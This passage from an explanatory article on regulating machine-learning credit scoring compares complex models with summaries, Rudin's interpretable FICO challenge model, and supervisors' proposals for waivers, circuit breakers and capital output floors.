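The idea was tested on about 300,000 credit card accounts with 518 inputs. In the first test, the regulator wanted similar outcomes for minority and other applicants, so the targeted summary used the five inputs that best predicted which group a person belonged to.

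| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.6 points | 0.0934 |
| Linear model with five inputs | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Any model, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Any model, targeted summary | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

With either summary, the complex model was both more accurate and more equal than the simple one. But the simple model was a weak baseline. A linear model with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, so most of the simple model's loss in accuracy came from discarding 513 inputs, not from being linear. The pattern was the same with ten and 20 inputs, but the researchers did not test an additive or monotonic network. Their results are a good argument against limiting lenders to tiny linear models. They provide little evidence about a rule that late payments must never improve a score, because a lender could follow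 that rule and still use hundreds of inputs and let them interact.

In the second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides prefer a complex model with a summary to a simple model. Their published errors support this only if the regulator chooses the simple model. If the lender chooses it, the lender's weighted error is about 0.123, lower than the 0.130 or 0.131 for a complex model with either summary, so the lender would prefer the simple model.

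The argument also depends on a very capable regulator, one that knows the data as well as the lender does and can work out its own ideal model before specifying any coefficients. In the tests, the regulator did this by training its own XGBoost model. A US lender might worry that adjusting scores through inputs chosen because they predict race would count as intentional discrimination under the amended Regulation B. The summary is for the regulator, so a refused applicant would still need reasons from a tool like those in the FinRegLab study.

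### Rudin's reply and the FICO challenge

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders seldom have to choose between accuracy and an understandable model. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a complex one. It also argues that explanations produced separately from the model are bound to be wrong some of the time. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, nobody knows which tenth of the people received a false account.

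For a 2018 competition, FICO released records of about 10,000 people who had applied for home-equity lines of credit, with 23 inputs for each, and invited researchers to build a complex model and explain it. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent credit inquiries. The model produces a risk score for each group and combines the scores into a final one. For many of the inputs, FICO had specified whether risk should rise or fall as the input increases, and the model follows these directions.

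This model was about as accurate as the neural networks it was compared with. Its connections are sparse because each input affects only its own group's score, but the model uses nearly all the inputs. A loan officer can see which group counted most against the applicant and then examine the inputs in that group.

The result shows that a complex model is not always more accurate, but the data suited Rudin's argument. FICO's experts had already reduced the credit files to 23 inputs, one of which was a summary of other risk measures, so a complex model had less left to learn. A lender with 652 raw inputs might lose more accuracy by using a simpler model, or preparing the inputs well might remove most of the difference.

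### When the explanation falls short

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for bank supervisors, accept much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc tools. They cite Rudin's point that explanations can be unfaithful to the model, and add that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. They suggest that supervisors could require interpretable models for critical decisions, or at least good explanations from several methods, but they would also let some models fall short of the standard.

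Under their proposal, a bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in various scenarios. If the complex model were "unambiguously and significantly better" and its explanations only slightly inadequate, the supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

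Supervisors are stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, since a bank gains when such a model underestimates risk. They could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or set a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody understands the fault. Suppose the standard formula gives a requirement of $100 million and the bank's model gives $60 million. The bank must hold $70 million with a floor of 70%, or $85 million with a floor of 85%.

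These safeguards protect the bank and its depositors better than they protect applicants. A circuit breaker does not explain a refusal to the applicant, and Regulation B has no waiver for models that predict well. A US lender could therefore satisfy a supervisor who adopted this proposal and still send unlawful refusal notices.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and incentives

The two sides disagree first about how much a constraint reduces accuracy, and neither the FinRegLab study nor the FICO challenge can settle that for lenders in general. A fair test would build a constrained and an unconstrained model with the same inputs and effort. Equifax's monotonic network nearly matched XGBoost in its European test, despite having fewer inputs, so the loss may often be small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a 2025 working paper by Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, *Constrained machine learning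 models for credit default prediction*, which proposes constraints during training to improve both prediction and interpretability.

They also disagree about how faithful an explanation has to be. A supervisor who checks a model for one known problem can use an incomplete summary if it covers that problem. An applicant needs the reasons for one decision, so a tool that is usually right is not enough. Rudin's objection is therefore stronger for refusal notices than for supervision. But even with an interpretable model, a lender may have to divide joint effects among inputs.

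Better software is least likely to resolve the disagreement about incentives. Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender exploits whatever the summary leaves out, but that the summary is honest. Real lenders may choose the tool, its settings and the reference applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate complex models to produce misleading explanations. Rudin points to a different motive, which is that companies can charge for a secret model while the people it misjudges suffer the consequences. A lender with this motive has little reason to find out whether a simpler model would do as well.

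Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a complex model for such decisions should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to make a similar comparison before they use a complex model. The supervisor could ask a lender to train a monotonic model on the same inputs as the complex model and test it on the same later period. If the difference in accuracy is negligible, the lender has little justification for the risk of giving applicants false reasons.
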